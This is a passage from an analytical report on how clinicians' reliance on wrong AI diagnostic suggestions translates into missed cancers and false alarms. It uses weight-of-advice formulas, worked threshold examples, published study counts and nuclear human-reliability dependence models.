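The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. Pálfi and colleagues had to exclude 7% of their responses for this reason. Cases lost this way include those where the doctor and the algorithm make exactly the same mistake. The advice may then make the doctor more confident in a wrong answer, which w doesn't measure.

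w can also mislead when the first estimate is close to the advice. If a dermatologist rates a lesion at 78, sees an AI rating of 80 and moves to 84, w is 3, although she has changed her rating by only 6 points. Researchers usually clip such values, counting anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0. Pálfi and colleagues clipped 3% of their responses. Clipping keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average, but it also hides cases where people overshoot the advice or move away from it.

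Rosbach and colleagues also used a version of w that needs no clipping because it always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still remaining to the advice. However, it ignores the direction of the move. Suppose an expert says 40%, the AI says 60%, and the expert ignores the AI but happens to say 45% the second time. The score is 5/20, or 0.25. If the expert happens to say 35% instead, the score is 5/30, or 0.17. The ordinary w would be 0.25 and −0.25, which average to zero, as they should for someone who ignores the AI. The pathologists' average of 0.51 on the 0-to-1 version is therefore also likely to be too high.

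For categorical answers, the average w is just the share of disagreements in which the doctor switched to the AI's answer, because there is no halfway point between, say, melanoma and an ordinary mole. BI-RADS categories are numbered, but they cover very unequal ranges of cancer risk, so w is hard to interpret for them too. The switch-to-wrong rate is more useful for tasks like these. When the AI was wrong, the dermatologists in Küper's study switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 82 of 569 cases, or 14%.

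### When following the advice is sensible

Suppose a doctor's estimates and an algorithm's are both right on average, and their errors are unrelated. To make the final estimate as accurate as possible, the doctor should give the algorithm this weight:

best w = D² / (D² + A²)

D is the typical size of the doctor's error and A is the typical size of the algorithm's (strictly, their standard deviations). If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the doctor is typically off by 20 points and the algorithm by 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8. Using that weight would reduce the doctor's typical error to about 9 points, which is lower than either's error alone.

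When the doctor and the algorithm tend to make the same mistakes, the doctor's opinion adds less. In this example, if the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the best weight on the algorithm's advice would be 1, which means copying it.

But the policy that works best on average still does harm when the algorithm is wrong. Suppose a doctor correctly puts a patient's risk at 10% and the algorithm mistakenly estimates 50%. If she gives the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.8, she ends up at 42%. Her reasoning is sound if nothing about the patient suggested that the algorithm was wrong. A positive weight on wrong advice therefore doesn't prove bias.

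By this standard, the GPs and dermatologists gave the algorithm too little weight. The GPs' weight of 0.54 was well below the best value, which was probably close to 1. In the cases where only the AI or only the dermatologist was right at first, the AI was right in 1,384 and the dermatologist in 569. Since the AI was right in about 70% of these cases, moving a tenth of the way was far too little.

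It would be better evidence of bias if doctors gave bad advice as much weight as good advice when the image shows which is which. The dermatologists came close to that. Their average w was about 0.1 for both right and wrong advice, and the difference was statistically significant but very small. Küper calls the difference substantial, but the figures suggest that the dermatologists kept most of their right answers by discounting nearly all advice, and that they had little ability to recognize the bad advice.

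## How does a given weight of advice translate into errors?

When a doctor moves toward an algorithm's wrong answer, the patient is harmed only if the decision changes. A radiologist whose estimate of cancer risk drops from 90% to 70% still orders the biopsy, but one whose estimate drops from 55% to 45% might not. To turn a weight of advice (w) into an error rate, we also need to know the doctors' initial estimates, the AI's estimate, and the threshold between the two decisions.

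### From a weight to an error rate

Rearranging the definition of w gives the final estimate:

F = (1 − w) × I + w × A

Suppose doctors take a biopsy if they put the chance of cancer at 50% or more (the threshold, t). A dermatologist's first estimate for a malignant lesion is 65% (I), and the AI's estimate is 20% (A). If she gives the AI's estimate a weight (w) of 0.3, her final estimate is 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 20 = 51.5%, which is just enough for a biopsy. If w is 0.4, her final estimate is 47% and she misses the cancer. Her final estimate equals the threshold when w = (I − t) / (I − A), which in this case is 15/45, or one third.

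Other doctors' first estimates for this lesion would differ. Suppose they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 15. The threshold of 50 is then one standard deviation below the mean, so 15.9% of doctors would miss the cancer without AI (the unaided error rate, b).

With the AI, a doctor misses the cancer when F is below t. Solving for I shows which doctors those are:

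I < t + (t − A) × w / (1 − w)

Call the right-hand side c. Doctors who start below c end up on the wrong side of the threshold, so the conditional error probability is

q = Φ((c − mean) / standard deviation)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point.

| w | First estimate needed (c) | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Error rate (q) | Successful checks defeated (d) |
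|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | −1.00 | 15.9% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 50 + 30 × 0.1/0.9 = 53.3 | −0.78 | 21.8% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 50 + 30 × 0.3/0.7 = 62.9 | −0.14 | 44.3% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 50 + 30 × 0.5/0.5 = 80 | +1.00 | 84.1% | 81% |

These inputs are illustrative but not unrealistic. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians' first estimates averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, although some of that spread may come from differences between patients.

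The error rate rises faster than the weight given to the advice. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 22 percentage points to the error rate, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 adds another 40. At a weight of 0.3, the average doctor ends at 51.5%, almost on the threshold, so a slightly higher weight moves many more doctors across it.

### Why the average weight isn't enough

The table assumes that every doctor moves part of the way toward the AI's estimate. Suppose instead that some doctors adopt that estimate of 20% outright and the rest ignore it. The average weight then equals the share who adopt it. All the adopters miss the cancer, and so do 15.9% of the others. With an average weight of 0.3, the error rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.159, or 41.1%.

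| Average weight | Everyone moves part of the way | Some adopt, the rest ignore |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.8% | 24.3% |
| 0.3 | 44.3% | 41.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 57.9% |

The two patterns give the same error rate at an average weight of about 0.25. Below that, partial movement causes fewer errors because small moves rarely cross the threshold. Above it, partial movement causes many more errors because nearly every doctor crosses the threshold, whereas in the other pattern the doctors who ignore the advice keep their own answers.

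Real doctors sometimes move partway towards the advice and sometimes adopt or ignore it entirely. The GPs studied by Pálfi and colleagues ignored the risk calculator in 29% of responses and adopted its figure in 27%, so the weight of advice in the remaining 44% must have averaged about 0.6 to produce the overall 0.54. Putting that mixture into the worked example gives an error rate of about 75%, compared with 91% if everyone had moved by 0.54 and 61% if everyone had either adopted or ignored the advice.

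The trial on imminent death also suggests a mixture of responses. Clinicians gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The standard deviation would be zero if they had all given it the same weight, and about 0.50 if 44% had fully adopted the advice and the rest had ignored it.

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) treats advice-taking as two steps. People first decide whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move. Its reanalysis of data from Logg and colleagues found that labeling advice as an algorithm's made people more likely to adopt it outright, but didn't make those who compromised move further. This distinction affects how many errors a given average weight produces. In one of Logg's experiments, the label raised the average weight from 0.30 to 0.45.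 In the worked example, an increase of that size would raise the error rate from 41% to 54% if it came from extra adopters, but from 44% to 74% if everyone moved further.

An average weight also mixes responses to good and bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When a person's first choice differed from the AI's, the person switched to the AI's choice 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% if it was wrong. The AI was right in most of these disagreements, so the overall switching rate, which is the average weight for yes-or-no answers, works out to about 29%.

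In the adopt-or-ignore version of the example, using the overall average weight of 0.29 gives a predicted error rate of 40%, while using the weight for wrong advice, 0.20, gives 33%. The weight should come from cases where the AI was wrong, because people followed bad advice less than good advice, even though they distinguished the two only weakly.

### Clear cases, borderline cases and the threshold

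Moderate anchoring adds few errors on clear cases but many on borderline ones. The next table keeps the AI's estimate at 20% and the standard deviation at 15, and varies how suspicious the lesion looks to the average doctor.

| Average first estimate | No AI | w = 0.1 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 36.9% | 45.6% | 70.0% | 95.2% |
| 65 | 15.9% | 21.8% | 44.3% | 84.1% |
| 75 | 4.8% | 7.4% | 20.9% | 63.1% |
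| 85 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 7.0% | 36.9% |

A doctor who starts at 55% crosses the threshold with a weight of only 0.14, while one who starts at 85% has to give the AI a weight of 0.54. So a weight of 0.3 adds 33 points to the error rate on the most borderline lesion and 6 points on the clearest. (The bottom row is rough, because a normal curve centered on 85 puts some estimates above 100%.)

Those 6 points are still a sevenfold increase. If a clinic sees six or more clear cancers for every borderline one, and the AI is equally likely to be wrong about either, most of the extra misses will be clear cancers.

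More extreme advice causes more errors among doctors who compromise between their own estimate and the AI's. With a weight of 0.3 and an average first estimate of 65%, their error rate is 24% if the AI's estimate is 40%, 44% if it is 20%, and 61% if it is 5%. Doctors who either adopt the AI's estimate or ignore it have an error rate of 41% in all three cases, because those who adopt it skip the biopsy whether the estimate is 40% or 5%.

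Few doctors have a threshold for acting of exactly 50%, because missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, give a probability for each condition and say whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. From these answers, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the typical radiologist considers a false alarm half as bad as a miss, and so should act whenever the probability is above one third.

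Lowering the threshold in the worked example from 50% to one third cuts the unaided error rate from 15.9% to 1.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raises it only to 4.2%. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms. In the mirror image of the original example, a benign lesion has an average first estimate of 35% and an AI estimate of 80%. With the threshold at one third, doctors wrongly order a biopsy for this lesion 54% of the time on their own and 93% of the time at a weight of 0.3.

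A low threshold may also help explain why access to the AI made the radiologists' decisions worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range, where it might seem too uncertain to mislead anyone. An estimate of 50% is well above a threshold of one third, so a radiologist who starts at 25% and moves just over a third of the way toward 50% will recommend follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues instead attribute the result to radiologists treating the AI's output as independent evidence, even though both had looked at the same X-ray. Both explanations could be true.

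GPs can give advice a high weight and still rarely change their decisions. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* reports that GPs gave the advice an average weight of 0.54 and changed how inclined they were to refer in 26% of responses, but reversed the decision in only 3%. British guidelines recommend an urgent referral when the risk of cancer is 3% or more, so a GP who lowers an estimate from 30% to 20% should still refer the patient.

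### How realistic are the assumptions?

The formula applies the same weight of advice to every doctor, so those who start further from the AI's estimate move more. With a weight of 0.3 and an AI estimate of 20%, a doctor who starts at 90% drops by 21 points, while one who starts at 55% drops by 10.5. But the doctor at 90% is probably more certain and harder to move. In the skin cancer experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, raters changed 14.7% of their diagnoses when they were confident and 37.5% when they weren't. The formula therefore probably overstates errors among doctors who start far from the threshold.

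Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by working with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. On this scale, moving someone from 90% to 80% takes about twice as much evidence as moving them from 60% to 50%. They estimated that radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. If half of all lesions are malignant, the error rate in the worked example is 37% with these weights, the same as with ordinary averaging and a w of 0.25. But a doctor who starts at 90% would drop to 83%, compared with 72.5% under ordinary averaging.

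The log-odds version also accounts for how common the disease is. An AI estimate of 20% is reassuring if half of all lesions are malignant, uninformative if one in five is, and alarming if one in a hundred is. The simple formula treats it the same in all three settings.

Another assumption is that doctors don't discount implausible advice. Suppose they move halfway toward the AI's estimate but ignore it when it is more than 40 points from their own. In the worked example, only doctors who start below 60% would then miss the cancer, and the error rate would fall from 84% to 37%.

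There isn't much sign that doctors protect themselves this way. The GPs gave distant advice only slightly less weight. Tschandl's raters switched more often when the AI gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than the one they had chosen. That is reasonable if the AI is usually right in such cases, but it means that its mistakes in those cases do more harm than they would if raters gave all advice the same weight. Evidence from outside medicine is more hopeful. Himmelstein and Budescu describe an experiment by Schultze and colleagues in which people estimated distances between European capitals and gave less weight to advice that was very close to or very far from their own estimates.

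The formula also assumes the doctor doesn't look at the image again. A second look should help, but perhaps not much. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, its errors are unrelated, and the doctor averages the two before considering the advice. The standard deviation falls from 15 to 10.6, and without AI the error rate halves, from 15.9% to 7.9%. With a weight of 0.3 on the advice, the error rate falls only from 44.3% to 42.0%, and with a weight of 0.5 it rises from 84.1% to 92.1%.

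The increase occurs because, at a weight of 0.5, the average doctor ends at 42.5%, on the wrong side of the threshold. Only doctors whose first estimates were unusually high still get the case right, and more careful reading makes such estimates rarer. At that weight, a second look helps only if it reveals something new or makes the doctor trust the AI less.

A more basic problem is that when software shows its answer first, the doctor may never form a first estimate. A radiologist who fails to notice a cancer has no starting estimate, such as 65%, to adjust. The formula therefore suits errors of commission much better than errors of omission.

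### Comparing the formula with real readers

Data from Küper's dermatologists allow a rough check of the formula. They gave the AI a weight of about 0.1, and their unaided error rate on the images with wrong advice was 49%. A rating of a malignant lesion had to be at least 61 to count as correct, and the wrong advice was around 20. By the formula, a dermatologist's first rating had to be higher by 41 × 0.1/0.9, or about 4.6 points, for the final rating to reach 61. If their first ratings had a standard deviation of 25, errors should rise by about 7 percentage points, as they did.

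This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the 25 is a guess. If one dermatologist in ten had instead adopted the AI's answer and the others had ignored it, errors would have risen by a similar amount, about 5 points.

Some products give only a label such as "Normal", so there is no A to put into the formula. Signal detection theory can still describe the effect. It assumes that a reader acts when an image looks suspicious enough to pass some cutoff. According to *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), a person using such an aid should lower the cutoff after an alert and raise it after an all-clear. In the worked example, a weight of 0.3 has the same effect as raising the cutoff from 50 to 62.9, or by 0.86 standard deviations.

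In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, wrong labels multiplied missed cancers many times over but less than doubled false alarms. On this scale, however, the two effects are fairly similar. The rise in misses corresponds to a shift of 1.1 to 1.5 standard deviations, and the rise in false alarms to a shift of 0.8 to 1.0. In the worked example, shifts of this size would require weights of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. None of these figures is precise, because the experiment had so few radiologists and only 12 wrong labels.

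The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues fit less well. A ten-second countdown raised the weight they gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48, which would increase the error rate in the worked example from 65% to 80%. But correct answers became wrong equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each time. With counts this small, a real increase could easily have gone undetected, and many of the estimates were probably too far from the 25% threshold for a slightly higher weight to move them across it.

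### What a study needs to publish

To convert weights into errors without guessing, a study has to publish the reader's first estimate, the AI's estimate, the reader's final estimate, the decision threshold and the true answer for each reading. An average weight and an accuracy score aren't enough, because they don't show how many readers were close to the threshold or whether readers moved partway toward the AI's estimate or adopted it completely.

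The threshold is the easiest of these to overlook. Doctors may not use the official threshold, such as the 3% for cancer referrals. Researchers can estimate the one they do use by asking for both a probability and a decision, as Agarwal and colleagues did. It may also differ from doctor to doctor. *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* describes asking GPs how they viewed missing a cancer compared with referring too many patients, to see whether their answers predicted their referrals. A study that collects the final estimate in a separate session also needs a group that answers twice without AI.

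Rosbach and colleagues published their participants' responses, which would allow a direct test of whether the formula predicts which readers cross the threshold. The responses cover 560 pairs of estimates, with a single threshold and many genuine AI errors. The GPs' responses are also public, but they include no deliberately wrong advice. The radiologists' data are available on request, according to *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*.

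## How likely is the human check to fail when the AI is wrong?

If a study records whether each reader was right before and after seeing a wrong suggestion, we can find the conditional error probability, q, by counting how often the check failed. It fails when a reader who was wrong stays wrong, or a reader who was right switches to a wrong answer. We don't need to know the threshold or how far any reader's judgment moved.

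So q depends on the unaided error rate (b), the switch-to-wrong rate (s) and the rescue rate (c), which is the share of wrong first answers that readers correct despite the wrong advice.

q = b + s(1 − b) − c·b

Suppose readers judge 100 cases that the AI got wrong, with b = 20%, s = 25% and c = 10%. They get 20 wrong at first. They then change 20 of their 80 right answers to wrong ones and correct 2 of their 20 wrong answers. That leaves 38 wrong, so q is 38%.

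The dependence fraction, d, is the share of otherwise successful checks that the wrong advice defeats:

d = (q − b) / (1 − b)

In the example, readers working on their own would have caught 80 of the AI's errors, but they catch only 62 after seeing its advice, so d is 18/80, or 0.225. The value of d is 0 if the advice makes no difference, 1 if readers never catch an AI error after seeing its advice, and negative if they do better with the wrong advice than without it.

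Random changes of mind raise s but cancel out in d. Suppose experts read 100 cases twice without AI, and 10 right answers become wrong while 10 wrong answers become right. If b is 20%, 80 of the first answers were right, so s is 10/80, or 12.5%, but d is 0. This makes d better for comparing experiments, especially those in which weeks passed between the two readings.

### Counting the dermatologists' answers

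Küper published all the counts we need. With 223 dermatologists and 24 images, there were 5,352 readings.

| AI's answer | First answer | Final answer | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 82 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 139 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
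| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |

The AI was wrong in 1,115 readings. The dermatologists' first answers were wrong in 546 of these, so b was 49.0%. They switched 82 of their 569 right answers to wrong ones (s = 14.4%) and corrected 3 of their 546 wrong ones (c = 0.5%). They ended up wrong in 546 + 82 − 3 = 625 readings, so q was 56.1%. The advice undid a net 79 of the 569 successful checks, so d was about 0.14.

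The advice seems to have caused nearly all of the 82 harmful switches. When the AI was right, the dermatologists changed only 6 of their 2,853 right answers to wrong ones, so they rarely made such switches on their own.

It isn't surprising that the dermatologists corrected so few cases. The only choices were benign and malignant, so when the AI was wrong, a dermatologist who also leaned the wrong way got the same answer from the AI and had no reason to reconsider. In tasks with more possible answers, the AI's mistake may differ from the reader's, and the disagreement could prompt a useful second look.

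Küper labels the 543 readings in the first row "detrimental reliance", a term from earlier research. The label is misleading because the dermatologists had given those wrong answers before they saw the AI's suggestions.

The strict scoring, which counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, inflates b. It could raise or lower d. Some of the 82 switches were probably small moves into the middle of the scale. But a dermatologist who moved from 55 to 30 after seeing the AI's answer would be scored as wrong both times, so the harm would not be counted. The data are public, so someone could rescore them with a single cutoff at 50.

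### Starting from the wrong error rate

Without AI, the dermatologists were wrong 36.1% of the time across all 24 images. A safety analyst who knew only this figure and assumed that human and AI errors are independent would predict that the human check also fails 36.1% of the time when the AI is wrong. The actual rate was 56.1%, which is 20 percentage points higher.

Thirteen of those points come from the images, because the dermatologists' error rate on the five images with wrong advice was 49.0% even without help. The other seven come from the advice, so an analyst who considered only anchoring would have missed the larger part of the problem in this experiment.

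The 13-point gap arose by chance, because Küper picked the five images at random. With a real product, the gap could be permanent and in either direction. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, for example, radiographers working without the AI did better on the examinations that it got wrong. The only way to find out is to measure b on the cases that the product gets wrong.

Knowing d doesn't fix a bad starting figure. An analyst who starts from 36.1% and applies a d of 0.14 gets 45%, which is still 11 points too low. The analyst would need a d of 0.31, more than twice its actual value, to get from 36.1% to the true figure.

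### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Küper summarizes the dermatologists' behavior with two other measures, both of which are better when higher. Relative AI reliance is the share of readings that the dermatologist corrected, out of those where the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. It was 10.0% (139 of 1,384). Relative self-reliance is the share of readings in which the dermatologist stayed right, out of those where the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. It was 85.6% (487 of 569), which is 1 − s.

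The human check worked in 490 of 1,115 readings, or 44%. Self-reliance was higher, at 85.6%, because it leaves out the 546 readings in which the dermatologist was already wrong.

The two measures are more informative together. Someone who never listens to the AI scores 0% for AI reliance and 100% for self-reliance, and someone who always copies it scores the reverse. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in a random tenth of disagreements scores 10% and 90%. In general, the scores add up to 100% for people who can't tell good advice from bad, and to more for people who can.

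The dermatologists corrected 10.0% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and gave up 14.4% of their right answers when it was wrong. Their scores add up to 95.6% (the 10.0% they corrected plus the 85.6% they kept), so their final answers show no ability to recognize bad advice. In the datasets pooled by Berger and colleagues, the switching rates were 34% toward right advice and 20% toward wrong advice, which gives a total of 114%.

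The dermatologists gave right advice slightly more weight than wrong advice, but this did not visibly improve their decisions. The strict scoring may have hidden some of the benefit.

### How nuclear safety analysts treat dependence

Engineers have long faced a similar problem in nuclear power plants, where several human actions may stand between a fault and an accident. If operators fail at the first action, they may be more likely to fail at the next, perhaps because they have misunderstood the situation. Human reliability analysts, who estimate how often people make such errors, call this dependence.

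The best-known method is THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) restates its five equations. In the table, N is the chance of failing at the second task if it doesn't depend on the first. The last two columns give the results for a very reliable person and for someone as error-prone as the unaided mammogram readers in the British experiment by Taib and colleagues.

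| Level of dependence | Chance of failing after an earlier failure | d | If N = 1% | If N = 29% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0 | 1% | 29% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.05 | 6% | 33% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.14 | 15% | 39% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.50 | 51% | 65% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

All five equations have the form N + d(1 − N). With b in place of N, this is the definition of d solved for q. We can picture a share d of people repeating the earlier failure automatically, while everyone else works as if it had never happened. For AI advice, this would mean that some doctors adopt the suggestion outright and the rest ignore it.

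Dependence matters most when people are otherwise reliable. A low level of dependence multiplies a 1% error rate by six but barely changes a 29% error rate. An expert who almost never makes a certain mistake when working alone may therefore be only a mediocre safeguard when the AI makes it.

The five levels are a useful vocabulary, but they aren't evidence about how strongly people's failures depend on one another. Analysts choose a level by judging how closely related the two tasks are and how close together they happen. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for the numbers and recommended revising them as data came in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

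Yang and Park tried to estimate d from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their eight published examples range from 0.20 to 1.00, which would put most of them well above THERP's moderate level. But each example is based on only one or two trials in which both actions failed.

The examples also use a very low N, 0.1%, taken from another method called SPAR-H. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) explain in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* that this figure is for simple actions such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Many of the students' tasks also involved gathering information or planning a response, and the students failed one of them about a third of the time. In one example, students who had failed an earlier action failed that task 53% of the time, which gives a d of 0.53 if N is 0.1% but 0.30 if N is 33%.

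Yang and Park reasonably avoided using the observed failure rate, because it may already include dependence on earlier actions. The best estimate for this example probably lies between 0.30 and 0.53. But when the starting error rate is too low, errors caused by ordinary difficulty look like dependence, as they did to the analyst who started from the dermatologists' average.

In SPAR-H, the analyst first works out the probability of an error and then adjusts it for dependence. The method includes a specific adjustment for a second checker.

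The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer guidance asks why the second failure becomes more likely. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, have the analyst check whether the two actions share a function or system, people, a location or a procedure, and whether they happen close together in time. The analyst then judges what the first failure would change about the second action, and gives each change a value, Pd. The probability of the second failure is:

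1 − (1 − N) × (1 − Pd₁) × (1 − Pd₂) × …

With only one change, this equals N + Pd(1 − N), so Pd plays the same role as d. The values most relevant to AI advice apply when the first failure affects how people understand the situation. If it biases them toward the wrong strategy, Pd is 0.05. If it leaves them with a wrong picture of what is happening, Pd is usually 0.3, and it can be 0.35 for actions that share a procedure. Kichline and colleagues cite the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example of a wrong picture, because operators did not add water when they thought it wasn't needed.

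These methods were designed for cases where one human failure follows another, so applying them to AI advice extends them beyond their original use. A wrong "benign" label could count as a bias or as a wrong understanding of the case, and the choice changes Pd by a factor of six. Kichline and colleagues tell analysts to select the highest level if they lack the information to choose one. Here that level would be about 0.3.

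Two of their other instructions apply differently to AI advice. They warn analysts not to count conditions that would have existed without the first failure. For AI, a blurry image therefore belongs in b, not d. The same warning would have prevented the analyst's mistake with the dermatologists.

They also say that a relevant success between two failures breaks the dependence. This rule shouldn't carry over to AI advice, where an analyst applying it might set d to zero whenever a doctor reads the image correctly before seeing the AI's answer. The dermatologists read the image correctly beforehand in 569 readings and still gave up 82 of those right answers.

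### What the experiments imply

The table below puts the main experiments on the same scale.

| Experiment | AI's mistake | b | q | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper, dermatologists | Both kinds | 49% | 56% | 0.14 |
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | Miss | 29% | 61% | 0.45 |
| Taib and colleagues | False alarm | 79% | 61% | Below 0 |
| Bernstein and colleagues, chest X-rays | Miss | 3% | 21–33% | 0.19–0.31 |
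| Bernstein and colleagues | False alarm | 51% | 81–86% | 0.60–0.71 |
| Alberdi and colleagues, older mammography software | Miss | 54% (other readers) | 79% | 0.54 |
| Brain scans, inexperienced readers | False alarm | 37% | 77% | 0.63 |
| Brain scans, very experienced readers | False alarm | 37% | 37% | 0 |
| Pesapane and colleagues, mammograms, human-first | Shifted category | 14% (assumed) | 34–48% | 0.23–0.39 |
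| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | Wrong category | 20% (stand-in) | 80% | 0.75 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | Wrong category | 19% (stand-in) | 75% | 0.69 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | Wrong category | 18% (stand-in) | 55% | 0.45 |

The figures for Taib and colleagues use the median reader in each session, so 0.45 isn't necessarily the median of the individual readers' values.

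The check can fail often even when d is low. The dermatologists had the lowest d of any group that the advice harmed, yet they left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected because they found the images hard even without advice. The chest radiologists lost a larger share of their right answers on the cancers that the AI missed, but they still caught at least two-thirds of those cancers.

Pesapane's experiment allows only a rough estimate, because the 180 human-first cases in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* appear to include some where the first impression was already wrong. The table is based on the same assumption as before, that about 14% of these first impressions were wrong. The upper figure for d, 0.39, applies if the radiologists corrected none of their initial errors, and the lower figure applies if they corrected all of them. d is probably nearer the upper figure,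 since the dermatologists corrected almost none of their initial errors.

The Dratsch figures include the highest d in the table, but they are the least trustworthy. Dratsch and colleagues never measured b, so the table uses the error rate on mammograms with right suggestions as a stand-in. That rate is probably too low, because the right suggestions may have helped. A low b makes d too high, because some errors the radiologists would have made anyway are counted as caused by the AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder than the rest, d is overstated even more.

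An error in b matters more for the very experienced radiologists. If the true b were 40% for everyone, d would fall from 0.75 to 0.67 for the inexperienced radiologists and from 0.45 to 0.24 for the very experienced ones. Even if b is far off, we can still conclude that wrong suggestions badly misled the inexperienced radiologists. We know much less about how strongly those suggestions affected the very experienced group.

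The simulation with doctors in training allows a fairer version of the same shortcut. Every case appeared with a right estimate for some residents and a wrong one for others, so differences between cases can't inflate d. Using the error rate with right estimates as b gives a d of 0.41 for the junior residents and about 0.02 for the senior ones. These figures may still be too high, but only because right estimates helped the residents.

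In the three experiments with a real baseline, d was between about 0.2 and 0.55 for cancers that the AI missed. That range runs from just above THERP's moderate level to just above its high level, so the nuclear guidance's value of 0.3 is a reasonable first guess. If d were 0.3, the chest radiologists would miss 32% of the cancers labeled normal, and they missed 21% to 33%. The British mammogram readers would miss 50%, and they missed 61%.

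No single value of d would work for false alarms. Setting d to 0.3 predicts a 66% error rate for the chest radiologists, well below the 81% to 86% observed. The British readers, however, did better with the false alarms than without AI. An analyst would need data on how the product displays its warnings and what the doctor has to do in response to one.

### When the AI and the reader are both wrong

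The chance that both the AI and the reader fail is the AI's error rate multiplied by q. Suppose an AI misses 5% of cancers, and readers respond to those misses as the British readers did. Out of 1,000 women with cancer, the AI would miss 50. If its advice had no effect, readers would also miss 29% of those 50, or about 15. With the observed q of 61%, they would miss about 31.

The chest X-ray results show that experts' accuracy without AI can be a misleading guide to how often they will catch the AI's errors. Radiologists working alone missed 2.7% of the cancers that the AI would later label normal. If the AI mislabeled 5% of cancers and its advice did not affect the radiologists' error rate, the AI and the radiologist would both miss 0.14% of cancers, or about 1 in 740. With the observed values of q, they would both miss between 1.0% and 1.7%, or roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 60.

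If d stayed at 0.45, making the British readers better at the task would help less than removing the influence of the advice. Even if training made them perfect on their own, their q would fall only to 45%, and the joint failure rate only from 3.1% to 2.3%. Removing the influence of the advice, without any training, would lower the joint failure rate to 1.5%. In practice, better readers might also resist wrong advice more, which would lower d.

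Halving the AI's error rate would achieve about as much as removing the influence of its advice, if q stayed the same. But q might change, because the cancers that a better AI still misses could be harder for people to see, and readers may trust a better AI more.

A second reader also helps less if both readers see the same wrong suggestion. Suppose two British readers examine each mammogram, either one can recall the patient, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. If the AI didn't influence them, both would miss 29% × 29%, or 8%, of the cancers that the AI misses. If it did, both would miss 61% × 61%, or 37%. For an AI that misses 5% of cancers, the chance that the AI and both readers miss a cancer rises from 0.4% to 1.9%. The real figures would probably be higher in both cases, because a cancer that one reader misses is often hard for the other.

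Errors that dermatologists make when the AI is right also harm patients. In Küper's experiment, the AI and the dermatologist were both wrong in 625 readings, or 11.7% of the total, compared with the 7.5% expected if their errors were independent. But the dermatologists also ended up wrong in 1,251 readings where the AI was right, twice as many. If they had ignored the AI, joint failures would have fallen to 546, but their total errors would have risen from 1,876 to 1,930.

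## What makes experts more or less likely to follow a wrong suggestion?

A doctor who ignored the AI would never make a mistake by following it, but would also lose its help. The dermatologists in Küper's study would have made more errors in total if they had ignored it. The most useful changes lower q, the error rate when the AI is wrong, without making doctors reject good advice. Researchers have tried changing when the suggestion appears, what the screen shows beside it, whether anyone keeps a record of it, and how long the doctor has to decide.

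### Reading first, then looking at the AI

Pesapane advises radiologists to read each case before seeing the AI's suggestion, but in the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues this only slightly reduced how often they followed an altered suggestion, from 36.1% of cases to 33.9%. The rates by experience in AuntMinnieEurope's report imply a difference of only one or two cases out of 60 for each pair of radiologists. With 180 cases in each order, chance could move the overall difference by about 10 percentage points either way, so reading first might prevent a third of these errors or none.

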